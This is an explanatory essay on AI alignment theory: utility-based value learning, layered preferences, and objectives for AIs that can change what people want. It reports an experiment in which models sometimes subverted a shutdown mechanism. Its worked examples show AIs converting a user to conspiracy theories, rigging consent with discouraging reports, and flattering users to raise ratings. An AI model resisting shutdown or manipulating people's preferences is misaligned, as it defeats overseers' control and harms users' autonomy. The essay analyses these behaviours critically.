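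Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a richer model called resource rationality, which treats many errors as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly. It gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer. If the woman sets a bedtime alarm after an afternoon's reflection, the AI should treat that as better evidence of what she wants than her failure to reach for the remote control at eleven. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the model may also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If it does, that is because it makes the normative assumption that people's considered choices reveal what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the approach and thought it extremely difficult to carry out.

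### What alignment researchers assume

Despite these problems, most research on making AI follow human values relies on utility functions. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those in which human values were a central concern. Two of the researchers answered a list of questions about each paper.

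| What the researchers looked for | Result | Agreement between annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% did | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Treats preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% did | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Defines or describes values | 79% did not | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Describes values only thinly, without social context | 66% did | 52.8% | 0.24 |
| Treats values as static | 53% did | 51.0% | 0.13 |

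Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Annotators who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by chance. If two people each said "yes" to a random 87% of papers and "no" to the rest, they would agree about 77% of the time, so 84.2% agreement is less impressive than it looks. The annotators discussed some of their disagreements but left others unresolved. Smart and colleagues write that agreement averaged around 85%, but the figures they list for 15 questions average about 70%. The annotators agreed only about half the time on whether a paper treated values as static, so we can learn little from the 53% figure.

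The first two results are more reliable, but less surprising given how the researchers chose the papers. As Smart and colleagues acknowledge, papers that cite well-known work on learning from human feedback are likely to use its methods, which train an AI to maximise a learned reward. The survey describes the thinking in one large research tradition up to 2024, and can't show how common other approaches are outside it. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, states that most widely deployed systems still rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences means matching their values, but it cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for this, so it isn't separate evidence.

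The most important finding for anyone checking an AI may be that most papers don't say what values are. A developer who reports that a system "follows human values" hasn't stated a utility function, so the checker can't begin her calculation.

### The case against preferences, and some replies

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject four assumptions: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should do so, that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. Their case includes the arguments about gaps, money pumps and noisy choice. They add that preferences are "thin", because a preference records that one option ranks above another but not why.

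The reasons behind a preference matter in new situations. Suppose a user prefers an AI that suggests piloting her plan over one that praises it. She may have this preference because she cares about honesty, or only because she wants to avoid losing money. If the AI later has the chance to tell her a harmless and profitable lie, only the first reason counts against it. Concepts such as honesty, beauty and health are "thick", meaning that they both describe and evaluate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI needs to learn them to predict what people would endorse.

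They accept that a single utility function is good enough for narrow jobs, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade price against quality. Their worry is about general assistants that work across many contexts. If r(s, c) is the reward for situation s in context c, such an assistant would maximise

U = r(s₁, c₁) + r(s₂, c₂) + … + r(sₙ, cₙ)

and the contexts are partly under its influence. If it earns 9 for answering an easy question and 5 for a hard one, it has a reason to steer users towards easy questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the AI should rank outcomes only within a given sequence of contexts and leave outcomes from different sequences incomparable, so that it has no reason to prefer easy questions to hard ones.

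For general assistants, they propose dropping preferences as the target. The AI should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A good tutor, for example, doesn't hand over the answers merely because the student would prefer it. Different AI systems could follow different norms, so nobody would have to combine everyone's preferences into one function.

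A defender of utility functions can accept much of this, because honesty and health can be inputs to a utility function, however complicated it is to judge whether an action is honest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that such a function would still assume that people can always trade one value against another, and would not show the reasons for each trade. The first objection depends on the small-improvement argument. The second seems right, but it applies only to using the function alone, and a developer could publish the reasons alongside it.

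Norms also leave trade-offs to settle. A good assistant should be honest, kind and discreet, but sometimes it can't be all three. Its choice will then favour one norm over another, and a critic could describe the pattern of its choices with a set of weights. Negotiation may not produce good norms either. *Position* (2026), a paper which argues for aligning AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, holds that people's preferences, even when coherent, often drive societies towards dysfunction. If so, the norms those people negotiate might do the same.

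The proposal to leave some outcomes incomparable doesn't guarantee that an AI won't interfere with its off-switch. Suppose an AI has no preference between running and shutting down, but prefers a lucky run to an unlucky one. It learns in advance which kind it would get, and 90% of runs are lucky. If it shuts down half the time in either case, the chances are 45% for a lucky run, 5% for an unlucky run and 50% for a shutdown. If it instead always shuts down when it would be unlucky, and 44.4% of the time when it would be lucky, the chances become 50%, 0% and 50%. The AI gets better runs by controlling when it shuts down, even though the overall chance of a shutdown stays the same.

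### Four alternatives

Several proposals keep parts of the utility framework and change the rest. The example of the business owner who ends critical conversations shows how they differ. Suppose the AI has found a serious flaw in her plan.

| Approach | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Stay uncertain about her utility function | Asks whether she wants to hear about problems |
| Rank some values in layers | Tells her, if honesty is in a higher layer than her satisfaction |
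| Infer values from other values | Tells her, because she wants the business to survive |
| Use richer descriptions of values and norms | Tells her in the way a good adviser would |

**Uncertainty about the human's utility function.** In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a utility function, but only the person knows what it is. Benavoli and colleagues set out the three principles behind this approach: the AI's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

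The main attraction is that the AI has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it could submit the owner's loan application, which is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to her. Submitting it without asking has an expected utility of 1, and doing nothing has 0. If the AI asks, and she knows which case it is, she will approve only the good application, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. In general, if U is the unknown utility of the action,

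E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value. A perfectly rational person's veto can never make the expected result worse.

People aren't perfectly rational, though. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 5 − 9e, which is better than acting alone as long as e is below about 44%. If the AI is instead 95% sure that the application is good, acting alone is worth 9.1 and asking is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so the AI should ask only if she errs less than about 4% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person is fallible, an AI will remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function.

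The approach still assumes that she has a utility function to learn. Somebody must also specify how her behaviour relates to her values, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed the AI can't learn from behaviour alone. If the developer supplies the noisy-choice formula but the person's errors are systematic, the AI may become confident in the wrong values and then stop asking.

**Incomplete and layered preferences.** Benavoli and colleagues also argue that AI systems need to allow for incomparable options and for values that take absolute priority over others. Their main example of an absolute priority is obeying an instruction to shut down. Suppose an AI gets 100 points for obeying and some number of points for finishing its task. If the task is worth 101 points, the AI scores higher by ignoring the instruction. Raising the reward for obeying doesn't solve this, because another task could be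 worth even more. A layered utility replaces the single number with a list, such as (obedience, task). The AI compares the first entries and looks at the second only to break a tie, so no task can outweigh the instruction.

The problem is practical. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and should take precedence over the user's instructions.

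Layers break the continuity axiom, under which a small enough chance of any loss is worth taking for some gain. If one plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of disobeying a shutdown instruction and another has a two-in-a-billion chance, the AI must choose the first plan, even if the second would cure a disease. In an uncertain world the first entries will rarely tie exactly, so the AI might never consider the second entries. A developer could tell it to ignore differences below some threshold, but would then have to choose the threshold.

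The developer also has to decide which values go in which layer, and what counts as evading an instruction. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that an AI would find it hard to learn from preference data that the value of shutting down depends on whether the person has asked for it. Someone also has to choose whether the AI should pick at random, keep to the status quo or ask when options are incomparable.

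Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) suggests that an AI could infer some of a person's values from their other values. People want many things because of other things they want. If the business owner wants her company to survive and a flaw would make it fail, she has a reason to want to know about the flaw, even though she usually leaves when she hears criticism. An AI that reasoned like this could handle situations in which it had never seen her choose, and wouldn't have to assume that every choice she made showed what she valued.

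Before the AI can make this inference, somebody has to tell it which of her values are basic. If it works them out from her behaviour instead, it faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. It also needs a rule for conflicts between her values. She might want the company to survive but care more about a quiet evening. Leaving the conversation would then be a reasonable choice, and the AI would be wrong to correct it.

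**Richer descriptions of values and norms.** *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for "thick models of value", which would describe what a value such as honesty involves and how it applies in a given setting, rather than just give a ranking. The paper also calls for aligning institutions together with AI systems, since an AI that faithfully serves a badly run company can still do harm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues outline three stages by which people might make decisions in these terms. First, a separate procedure for each value evaluates the options. Next, the person weighs the values against one another where the context allows it, and leaves some options unranked where it doesn't. Finally, the person chooses using this partial ranking. For the flawed plan, an AI built this way might find that praise is kind but dishonest, criticism is honest but harsh, and proposing a pilot is honest and fairly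 kind. It might decide that honesty comes first for an adviser, which rules out praise. Its choice between the pilot and criticism could depend on how blunt the user has asked it to be.

A checker would have more to examine than a single score, because she could dispute the judgement that praise is dishonest or the decision to put honesty first. But someone still has to write the descriptions, decide whose understanding of honesty they record, and say how the weights change between contexts. If the AI leaves the pilot and criticism unranked, the checker can confirm that it was right to avoid praise but has no single optimal action to compare its choice with.

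## How to evaluate actions that change what people want

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagines someone who offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The drug gives no pleasure, and the desire isn't painful as long as you satisfy it promptly. You always can, because he will supply the drug for the rest of your life.

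An AI that maximises the sum of your satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, should make you the same offer. Suppose you satisfy ten desires of strength 1 on an ordinary day, and the craving has a strength of 20. The drug raises your daily score from 10 to 30. Parfit expected most people to refuse it. He distinguished between adding up a person's desires and asking which life she would prefer as a whole. Most people prefer a life without the addiction, even if they could always satisfy the craving.

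Asking which whole life you prefer works if the AI can't change your preference. But an AI that can give you a craving may also be able to make you prefer the life of a well-supplied addict, and you would then have the life you preferred. So the rule has to specify whether to count your preference before the injection or after it.

### Two ways to satisfy a preference

An AI can satisfy a preference by changing the world or by changing the preference. If the business owner wants profits and has none, the AI can raise her profits or make her stop wanting them. Both actions get the same score if the score measures only whether her preferences match the facts.

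Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that changing a preference is sometimes right. Her first case is a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents can't satisfy the wish, so they should try to interest her in painting or sport. In the second case, Ann has grown up and is planning a honeymoon with Ben. She wants the mountains and he wants the sea, and they can afford only one trip. The only way to satisfy both is to change what one of them wants.

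One objection is that people also have preferences about their preferences. Ann may want nobody to interfere with her ambition, so changing it would frustrate a second desire. Zinke replies that the parents could change the second desire first, and then the ambition. Nothing they did would go against a preference that Ann still had. This is a good defence of the theory, but it also shows how little the theory protects her.

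Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she wants it to be even as strongly as possible. If everyone used the machine, every preference in the world would be satisfied, so a theory that values only satisfaction would imply that we are all obliged to use it.

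To avoid this result, Zinke considers a rule that one should satisfy people's actual preferences, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. The rule gives the right answer about the machine, but she doubts that anyone who values only satisfied preferences can justify it. The natural justification is that people should determine their own desires, which is a value separate from satisfying preferences. The rule also depends on what counts as "impossible". If lessons that cost her family's savings gave Ann a 1% chance of success, the rule would require her parents to pay for them.

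### A model with changing preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to people whose preferences change. Their model has five parts:

- the possible states of the world outside the person, s;
- the person's possible "cognitive states", θ, which include preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she evaluates things;
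- the actions the AI can take, a;
- the probabilities of the next world state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober man can judge how bad it would be for a friend to hand him his car keys when he is drunk. He may judge the same act differently once he is drunk, and the model includes both scores.

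A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the whole horizon. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the AI could bring about. There is then no optimal policy until somebody decides which cognitive state's scores to use.

In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to normal.

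| Who does the scoring | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | 100 |

No policy is optimal for both ordinary Bob and the believer. Never showing the theories is best by ordinary Bob's scores, even if he comes to believe them, while always showing them is best by the believer's scores.

It seems natural to score each moment by what the person wants at that moment, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. Bob starts out normal, so the first conspiracy theory scores −100. By the next step he is a believer, and each further one scores 100. Over H steps, the totals are

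showing them every time: −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

doing nothing: 10H

Over two steps, influencing Bob scores 0 and inaction scores 20. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and inaction scores 30, so the AI should convert him. The same is true for any longer horizon.

### Objections to the conspiracy example

Someone who trusts the real-time score may answer that Bob really is better off if the numbers are right, because he had one bad step followed by a lifetime of good ones, as people do when they learn to swim. But adding up the steps is meaningful only if ordinary Bob and the believer measure satisfaction on the same scale. Sharing a body doesn't give them a common scale, so comparing them raises the same problem as comparing Ann's satisfaction with Ben's.

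Another reply is that ordinary Bob should have given the conversion a lower score if he really minded it. If he scored the first step at −100 times the number of steps, influencing him would never be worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues point out that the believer could then raise his own scores in response, and so on without end. Each would be choosing scores to outweigh the other's, so the scores would no longer measure how much he cares.

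They also construct a case in which maximising the real-time score means acting against both the person's original preferences and the altered ones. At each step, doing nothing scores 5 by the original preferences and 25 by the altered ones, while influencing the person scores 0 and 20. Both sets of preferences favour doing nothing, but both options score higher by the altered ones, so the AI gains by changing the person's preferences. Over ten steps, doing nothing scores 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping scores 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185.

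The person's higher scores in the altered state might mean that she is happier there, and that the AI should put her there, if the scores measured happiness on a common scale. But if they only record what she would say in each state, she may just be rating more generously after the change.

### Serving the preferences a person starts with

The obvious fix is to score everything by the preferences the person had at the beginning. An AI that did this would leave ordinary Bob alone, and it could also honour commitments. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An AI that follows her initial preferences refuses, as she first asked it to.

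But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI arrives, the AI will keep him believing. If he happens to stop, it will show him more conspiracy theories until he believes again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead an AI to change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued it, but an AI could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate it, and each step will be worth −10 by his new preferences. Suppose each step as a poet is worth +10 by his original preferences. An AI that serves those original preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there. After 1,000 steps, its total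 is about 10,000 by his original preferences and about −10,000 by his new ones.

The problem with the AI's choice is that it gives the older Derek's preferences no weight. The AI would keep him writing even if poetry scored −10,000 a step by those preferences. One might still side with the younger Derek, because people do accept misery for an ambition, and some of them are glad they did.

A cooking game shows both problems. The player can carry onions or deliver soups, and comes to like whichever job he does more often. Each soup needs three onions, so a player who likes carrying onions has more chances to do what he likes. If he starts out caring only about deliveries, a robot that maximises the real-time score has reason to block the plates until he gives up and carries onions. A robot that serves his initial preferences has reason to stop him from ever carrying onions, in case he comes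 to like it.

### Two stories with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and energetic Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Energetic Diana even wants the AI to nudge her on days when she is tired and won't welcome it.

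These numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people think the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so by those people's standards it will get at least one wrong.

Some may respond that the model leaves out morally relevant facts, such as the falsehood of the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that anyone could include every such fact in the model of an AI that talks to people about any topic. Others may reject the verdict about Diana, since a tired person can reasonably want to be left alone. In both cases, the disagreement is about when influence is acceptable, and more data on Bob's or Diana's preferences would not settle it.

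### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, Bob starts as a non-believer and the horizon is longer than two steps.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | What the AI does to Bob | What it does to Derek | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those he has at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Rewards creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
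| Final | Those he has at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Locks preferences in, or makes his later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Can't help him improve on how he would have developed anyway |
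| Constrained real-time | Those he has at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | May rule out almost any action |
| Myopic | Those he has now, counting only the next step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Can't plan, and may still influence him |
| Privileged | One set that the developer picks | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Somebody has to pick |
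| Unanimous | All the sets he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

The final-preferences objective gives the AI the most freedom to manipulate, though it sounds wise because people often judge an experience better in hindsight. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, because Bob does the scoring after he has become a believer.

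The natural-shifts objective avoids lock-in by letting the standard change as the person would have changed on his own. It still gives the wrong result for Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet if the AI had done nothing. The privileged objective uses idealised preferences, so how well it works depends on which ideal is chosen. It too can push a person away from those preferences.

Carroll and colleagues also tested the objectives on clickbait, on Diana and on a man who worries about how much water he drinks. They judged that only the constrained and unanimous objectives avoided a clearly bad result in all five examples, though they invite readers to disagree. Those objectives did so mostly because the AI's best choice under them was to leave people alone.

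### The effect of a longer horizon

If influencing a person raises an AI's score because the AI counts many future steps, a developer could have it count fewer. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this for cases where the person has two possible sets of preferences, the AI can switch them from the first to the second but not back, and chance plays no part. If the AI can achieve a higher long-run average real-time score after the switch than without it, then every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough, and the objective creates what they call an influence incentive.

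This is because the AI loses points once, when it makes the switch, but gains them at every later step. If changing what someone wants loses the AI 1,000 points and then gains it 0.1 points a step, the AI comes out ahead after 10,000 steps. An assistant that people use all day could take that many steps within a few months, so even a tiny gain per step could outweigh the initial loss.

A short planning horizon prevents some influence, since an AI that plans two steps ahead can't learn a scheme that takes five. But it can also make the AI overlook later harm. Suppose a misleading headline scores 12 today and destroys so much trust that everything scores 5 from tomorrow on, while honest news scores 10 every day. An AI that counts only today picks the headline, while one that counts two days picks the news, because the headline totals 17 and the news totals 20.

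Some influence on what people want is optimal only for planning horizons of intermediate length. In one constructed example, influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then gains 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction gains 1 point per step. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would make influence optimal when it hadn't been before.

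### Requiring every possible self to agree

The last objective in the table starts from a condition that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. A policy π meets it if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the AI could bring about

where EU_θ is the expected total by the preferences of θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for some θ without making it worse for another.

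This allows some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to be a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up with, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that remaining stuck is worst. The AI may therefore recommend either career. It doesn't have to compare scores between selves, because each self only compares a policy with inaction on its own scale.

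The condition often permits no action, because every policy other than inaction fails if inaction is the single best policy by the standards of even one possible self. It rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories because of ordinary Bob's scores, but it also rules out the exercise because of tired Diana's.

The veto also extends to selves that the AI has no plan to create. Suppose someone could misuse a tutoring program to turn a pupil into a person who despises mathematics. That person would prefer no lessons, so the condition forbids the program from teaching the actual pupil. A developer could exclude such selves, but would then be deciding which preferences should count, which the condition was supposed to avoid.

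"Doing nothing" needs a definition as well. For a social media feed, it might mean showing posts in chronological order, showing them at random, or having no feed. A policy could do better than one of these baselines but worse than another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful action passes, the developer should ask whether to build the system at all.

### Consent as a condition

Requiring an AI to get people's consent before changing them may not be enough, because the AI can influence whether they agree. In *Friendship is Optimal*, CelestAI needs consent before it alters a mind, and it gets consent from Lars by making him miserable first. Stuart Armstrong, who helped to prove that choices alone don't reveal values, has pointed out that an AI with the rule "pursue a goal if the human agrees to it" scores well by getting the human to agree to goals that are easy to achieve.

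Suppose an AI asks the business owner to approve a goal and then scores itself from 0 to 10 on how well it achieves that goal. If she refuses, it scores 0.

| Goal and how the AI asks | Chance she agrees | Score if she agrees | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the business thrive, asked plainly | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Make her content with a failing business, asked plainly | 30% | 9.9 | 2.97 |
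| The same, after a month of discouraging reports | 90% | 9.9 | 8.91 |

The AI does best by discouraging her for a month and then offering to make her content. This doesn't break the rule, because she agrees to the offer. The AI doesn't need to lie to her if there is enough real bad news to report.

The rule would be safer if nothing the AI did could change the chance of her agreeing. Armstrong and several colleagues later called a way of learning goals "unriggable" if the AI's actions can't shift what it should expect to learn. The rule fails this test, because the month of discouraging reports raises the chance of agreement from 30% to 90%. But almost any wording of a question affects the answer, so a developer would have to pick one neutral wording and require the AI to use it.

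Even a neutral question may not be enough when the change is large. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach a person things she couldn't have known beforehand and change what she cares about. She can't consult her future preferences, because she doesn't know what it will be like to have them. Her consent would be real but less informed than consent to a minor change. Paul suggests that a person facing such a choice ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. An AI can ask her that question, but it should not answer it for her.

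### Removing the reason to influence people

Two designs try to remove an AI's incentive to change what a person wants. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021) proposed that an AI score every part of a plan by the present reward function, even the parts that come after the function may have changed. Suppose the business owner dislikes flattery and would score it at 2 a day, but after a month of coaxing would love it and score it at 9. An AI that plans by her present preferences still scores the later flattery at 2 a day, so it gains nothing by coaxing her. If she changes her mind on her own, the AI uses her new preferences from then on.

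An AI that foresees the update has a reason to prevent it, because its later actions would serve preferences it doesn't currently count, but an AI that plans as if no update will happen has no such reason. Carroll and colleagues show that the second version resembles the initial-preferences objective, except that it replans at every step. This AI would push Derek into poetry while he was ambitious and stop once he was unhappy. That is kinder than keeping him there forever, but it still gets him into a life he hates. The AI would also keep feeding conspiracy theories to Bob if he already believed them.

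Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2022) proposed path-specific objectives, which count an action's effects except those that come from changing something the AI shouldn't try to control, such as a person's tastes. Suppose a viewer would score a documentary at 6 and an angry rant at 3, but watching a rant today would make her score another one at 10 tomorrow. A path-specific objective would ignore that increase because it comes from a change in her tastes, so the AI would choose the documentary.

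| What the AI shows on both days | Ordinary total | Total by the tastes she would have had anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Angry rants | 3 + 10 = 13 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Showing rants gives the higher ordinary total. But if the AI scores tomorrow's programme by the tastes the viewer would have had without its influence, it gains nothing by changing her tastes, so it shows documentaries.

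Both designs remove the AI's motive to influence people's tastes, but the AI can still influence them. If a cooking programme scored 7 by the viewer's natural tastes and also happened to make her obsessed with food, the AI would show it. Farquhar and colleagues' approach therefore assumes that tastes are stable enough that an AI with no incentive to change them won't change them much by accident. Carroll and colleagues note that Farquhar's own simulation of a recommender system didn't meet this assumption. For this reason, they count any optimal policy that changes how preferences develop as influence, whether or not the AI gains from the change.

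### Philosophers on changing selves

Philosophers have asked how a person should choose for herself when the choice will change her. Krister Bykvist holds that she should consider how each person she could become would evaluate the life that person would have, rather than rely on one moment's point of view. This is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to emigrate. But in Bob's case it seems to favour the conversion, because the believer scores his own life at 100 a step and ordinary Bob scores his at 10. As Carroll and colleagues object, it counts a future self's evaluation even if that self is the result of manipulation.

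Richard Pettigrew's proposal is to take a weighted average of the selves' utilities. By ordinary Bob's preferences, showing a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing loses 110 points a step. By the believer's, it gains 200. If the believer has weight w, the AI should show it only if

200w > 110(1 − w)

which requires w to be above about 35%. This puts the disagreement in a single number, which people can then argue about. It also lets past and future selves count without giving any of them a veto.

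It is unclear where the weights should come from. If the AI uses the weights Bob would choose today, the believer may get 0%. If it asks him again each week, a little influence might raise the figure to 10%, then 40%, and the AI could then make him a believer with his approval. Carroll and colleagues also worry that reassessing the weights at each decision can produce inconsistent plans. They doubt that one can separate Bob's weights from his utilities, since his −100 may already reflect how little he wants to become a happy conspiracy theorist. The average also assumes that the selves' utilities share a common scale. Paul has said that she doesn't find the proposal convincing.

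Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that a small nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that she is better off. Pettigrew replied that a nudge that manipulated her preferences could pass that test, so he proposed requiring her approval both before and after. Carroll and colleagues' condition extends his idea to long sequences of actions and to every self the AI could create. Pettigrew's version is less strict because it doesn't require approval from selves that never come about, but tired Diana's objection would still rule out the nudge.

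### Legitimate change

These proposals mostly evaluate a change by asking people at various times whether they like it. Nora Ammann, who writes on AI alignment, puts more emphasis on how the change comes about. She considers a change of values more legitimate if the person can still steer it, for example by reflecting on what is happening and turning back. Diana can try exercising for a week and stop, but Bob's feed may have hidden everything that could have made him reconsider. Ammann also warns that an AI could do harm by preventing legitimate change, as happens to the believer whom the AI won't let recover.

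Judging the process lets us distinguish Bob from Diana even though their scores are the same, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which values a person should end up with. But hard cases remain. An AI could always let people opt out and still be so persuasive that nobody did, so somebody would have to decide how much persuasion is too much.

*Constructive Alignment* tries to turn such judgements into rules. It models preferences in layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and tracks the person's beliefs separately. The AI should use its best estimate of her well-being to improve it, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints.

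| Constraint | What it requires | What the developer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of her preferences don't conflict too much | How to measure conflict, and how much to allow |
| Reflective endorsement | She approves of what happened, judged by her final preferences | When the final moment comes |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from a baseline | The baseline and the limits |
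| Epistemic integrity | Her factual errors don't grow | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants | Which options matter |

Reflective endorsement alone wouldn't protect Bob, since the believer is pleased with his conversion, but bounded influence might. Let's say the distance between ordinary Bob and the believer is 1. If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories at each of ten steps, he is at distance 1 from ordinary Bob for nine of them. The total is 9, so a limit of 5 would forbid it. But Diana's numbers are the same, so that limit would also forbid her training programme. The developer could choose a different baseline for her, such as the progress she would make with a human trainer. That would give the right answer, but only because the developer had already decided that exercise was a good influence.

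Epistemic integrity does better because it distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's using information that their scores don't contain. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while exercise needn't affect Diana's. The constraint doesn't help when no facts are in dispute. Derek could know everything about a poet's life and still come to hate it, and the person in Parfit's example knows exactly what the drug does.

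An AI can even increase someone's inner coherence by changing them for the worse. For the woman who means to be asleep by eleven but watches another episode, an AI could reduce the conflict by helping her to stop or by making her care less about sleep. *Constructive Alignment* expects conflicts between layers to be resolved by changing the lower layer to fit the higher one, as when someone works so hard to support a family that the family suffers. But the measures of conflict it suggests are symmetrical, so they would show the same improvement if her values changed to fit her urges.

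The framework therefore doesn't avoid the choice that Carroll and colleagues describe. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that its constraints reflect normative choices and aren't the only correct ones. The framework's advantage is that it turns these choices into explicit limits and baselines, which a checker can inspect and dispute before the AI acts. The checker should examine the baseline most closely. If the baseline is what would happen without the AI, a strict limit on influence would keep the AI from addicting a healthy person to Parfit's drug, but also from helping an addict quit.

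## What happens when AI systems are trained on user approval

Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots optimise real versions of the scores invented for Bob, Diana and Derek, such as clicks, replies and thumbs-up ratings, and researchers have studied some of the effects. Companies use these measures because a general goal gives little guidance about individual choices. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, the aim of keeping users entertained doesn't help a platform decide which post to show a particular person next, so the platform needs a stand-in that it can measure and predict for every post.

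### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose a developer can see how a user rates a chatbot's reply, but not how much the reply benefits the user over the next year. Suppose also that the chatbot can vary how many compliments it gives the user.

| Compliments in the reply | Rating | Benefit after a year |
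|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | −3 |

Suppose human advisers rarely pay more than one compliment at a time. If the developer studied only their replies, she would find that the higher-rated ones also did more good, and she would reasonably conclude that ratings are a fair stand-in for benefit. But a chatbot that maximises the rating pays four compliments, and the benefit falls to −3. The link between rating and benefit was real, but it held only over the range that people had tried. (Taylor's quantilizer, which stays close to what people already do, is a response to this problem.)

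A rating can also exaggerate an improvement without harming the user. Suppose each draft's rating is its quality plus its charm, which vary independently and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. If the chatbot writes 1,000 drafts and sends the highest-rated one, which is 4 points above average, only 2 of the 4 points come from quality on average. The user still gets a better draft than usual. But if charm has three times the standard deviation of quality, quality accounts for only a tenth of the top draft's lead over the average.

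Finally, the chatbot might raise its rating by changing the person who gives it, which is the influence incentive from the previous section.

### Ranking tweets by engagement

In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. This treats engagement as a revealed preference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the ranking system selected tweets that users said they wanted.

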